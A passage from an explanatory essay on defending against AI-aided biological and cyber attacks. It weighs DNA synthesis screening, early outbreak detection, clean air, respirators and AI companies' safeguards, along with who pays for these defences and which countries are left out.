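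| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers are considering a law |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants ordinary researchers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily, because they would soon stop supporting a system that obstructed them.

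ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an August 2026 RAND report on attacks at least ten times worse than Covid-19. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials could stop a lone person with little training, but mostly would not stop a state programme, which other countries would have to deter. They propose nine overlapping defences, and suggest that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warnings. A strange DNA order and a strange chatbot conversation may each look harmless to a company that sees only one of them.

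### When prevention fails

Defences against the disease itself work regardless of who released it, and most of them also work against natural outbreaks. Amodei supports them but expects little from them, because a contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He writes that unless the response is "lightning quick", much of the damage will be done before it takes effect.

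A virus can spread faster than a vaccine can be developed. If infections double every three days, one case becomes more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people stay at home or become immune. But the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine that had completed large trials came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days, which would still be too slow to contain such an outbreak without other measures. Vaccines made in advance would be ready at once, but somebody has to guess which diseases to prepare for.

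Early detection gives slower defences more time to work. Ordinary tests look for a particular disease, but laboratories can also sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 would give about 20 days' more warning, which is useful only if somebody with authority acts on it.

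American biosecurity systems are not ready for this. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a test that exposed failures in biological monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) is harsher and calls American biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat.

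Cleaner air avoids much of Amodei's objection because it can work before anyone knows there is an outbreak. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles whatever they contain. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, inactivate airborne microbes in occupied rooms. Very little of the light gets past the outer layers of the skin and eyes. British and American researchers reported in 2022 that such lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. A busy school is a harder setting than a test chamber. The lamps can also produce ozone, so they need good ventilation, and there is little evidence yet on the effects of exposure over many years.

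These measures can shrink an outbreak without stopping every infection, as long as each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect 2.5 people, preventing just over 60% of infections is enough. Cleaner air in offices and schools might not achieve this alone, because people also infect each other at home, but it could if combined with other precautions.

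A well-fitting respirator filters out most airborne particles, including those carrying a pathogen that nobody has identified, and reusable ones can be stored for years. Respirators protect only people who have them and wear them properly. Hospital staff, power station operators and food delivery drivers would need them first, because everyone else depends on these workers doing their jobs. Neither respirators nor clean air would help much against a disease that spreads through food or water.

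### Rebuilding the skill barrier

AI companies' safeguards, by contrast, are meant to keep the ability to do harm scarce, as it was before AI. They are not designed to stop experts, such as a virologist who does not need the answers a chatbot refuses to give a novice.

Besides trained refusals and filters, an AI company can use vetted access, limiting a model's strongest abilities to people whose identity and workplace it has checked. This comes closest to the old arrangement, in which people acquired dangerous skills inside institutions. That arrangement did not stop Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. A company can also withhold a model or release it to defenders first.

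Amodei says filters against biological misuse make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A company that dropped its filters would save that money, while everyone would share the extra danger. When he wrote in January 2026, nothing required companies to keep their filters, so he worries that competition will push them to drop them. He wants governments to start with transparency rules and thinks targeted laws on biological weapons may be needed soon.

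Schneier considers such safeguards temporary at best. He expects people to copy open-weight models from one computer to another, as script kiddies did with hacking tools, and the copies will have no guardrails. For the same reason, he thinks having AI models report malicious requests to the police "could buy us a few months at best". He also thinks removing dangerous knowledge from models won't work, because a doctor who can treat poisoning also knows how to poison. Rescorla agrees that keeping open-weight models from criminals is impractical, since capable ones are already widely available.

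Schneier's case is strongest for hacking. His claim that smaller open models are just as good as the leading companies' models is overstated if open-weight models were still some months behind in the second half of 2026. But the knowledge needed to repair software overlaps almost completely with the knowledge needed to attack it. In biology the overlap may be smaller, since most researchers never need to know how to make a virus more dangerous. Developers might be able to leave some of that knowledge out of a model without making the model much less useful, though someone with the right data could put it back.

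### What to do with a few months

Delaying AI's effect by a few months would help somewhat even if nobody used the time to build defences. By Righetti's figures for lone biological attackers, a six-month delay would avoid roughly a 0.4% chance of an epidemic. But once the delay ends, the higher risk applies every year unless somebody has built a defence by then.

Whether six months is long enough depends on the defence. The table assumes that work starts or continues now, in December 2026, and finishes on time.

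| Lasting defence | Time until ready | Months exposed if safeguards fail now | Months exposed if they hold for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the hospital's appointment system | 9 months | 9 | 3 |
| Full force of the American DNA policy | About 10 months | 10 | 4 |
| The hardest of RAND's nine defences | More than 4 years | More than 48 | More than 42 |

In six months, the hospital could finish two thirds of the work. The hardest biological defences would be at most an eighth complete, so safeguards would have to last much longer, or the building would have to go much faster. An organisation that waits for safeguards to fail before it starts building will be no better prepared for the delay.

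Anthropic let Mozilla use a powerful model before attackers had anything similar, so Mozilla's developers could repair flaws that the first criminal with an equivalent model could otherwise have exploited. The repairs will last after other models catch up. Schneier would probably approve, since he also thinks any solution will involve using AI for defence.

Even measures that control materials may be temporary. The U.S. Senate's version of the DNA screening bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops something more comprehensive. Amodei expects prevention to remain the main protection against biological attack until technology shifts the balance towards defence. If he is right, protection will depend until then on safeguards that Schneier thinks can't work for long, which is a good argument for spending heavily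 on detection and clean air now.

### Who pays

The people who pay for a defence are often not the ones it protects. A DNA supplier that screens every order pays for the screening, but everyone benefits if it prevents a pandemic. Competitors that don't screen can charge less, so some American suppliers have asked for a law that applies to the whole market. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) supports mandatory screening for these reasons and predicts that the cost per order will fall as more companies screen.

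A law could still favour big suppliers, which can more easily afford lawyers and software. Mehta and Hopkins suggest public standards and independent screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU funding and purchasing, and an EU-wide law. A law would make every supplier pay for screening, rather than just the most conscientious ones that follow voluntary guidance, and suppliers would presumably pass much of the cost on to their customers.

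Other defences also depend on people who get little of the benefit. A volunteer who maintains free software may have to repair flaws in code that large companies use without paying. Landlords would pay for cleaner air that mostly benefits tenants and the people they meet. Banks can recover the cost of refunding victims by charging all customers slightly more, which works better because most customers could become victims.

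### Who is left out

Some defences spread with almost no effort. When engineers fix a flaw in a popular phone operating system, the fix can protect people in poor and rich countries alike if their phones still receive updates, though many cheap and old phones don't. Encrypted messaging apps are free, and people can use them without their country first building an institution.

Requiring suppliers to screen orders can also protect people in other countries. American customers buy about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep American customers. China and India have no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already say they follow an industry standard. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis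 screening* describes an international technical standard published in 2024, but no country has to adopt it. Suppliers may also need guidance before they can follow a law. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, France has added synthetic DNA to its list of controlled materials but has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

The remaining defences need institutions. Sewage monitoring requires laboratories and trained staff, and refunding fraud victims requires a regulator that banks obey. Even a country that can buy a vaccine may have to wait for it. By the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating against Covid-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

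An open-weight model is available in all these countries on the day it is released. A developer who decides that a model is safe to publish because American banks, hospitals and laboratories can cope with it is also making that decision for countries where the power company has two engineers and nobody tests sewage for disease.
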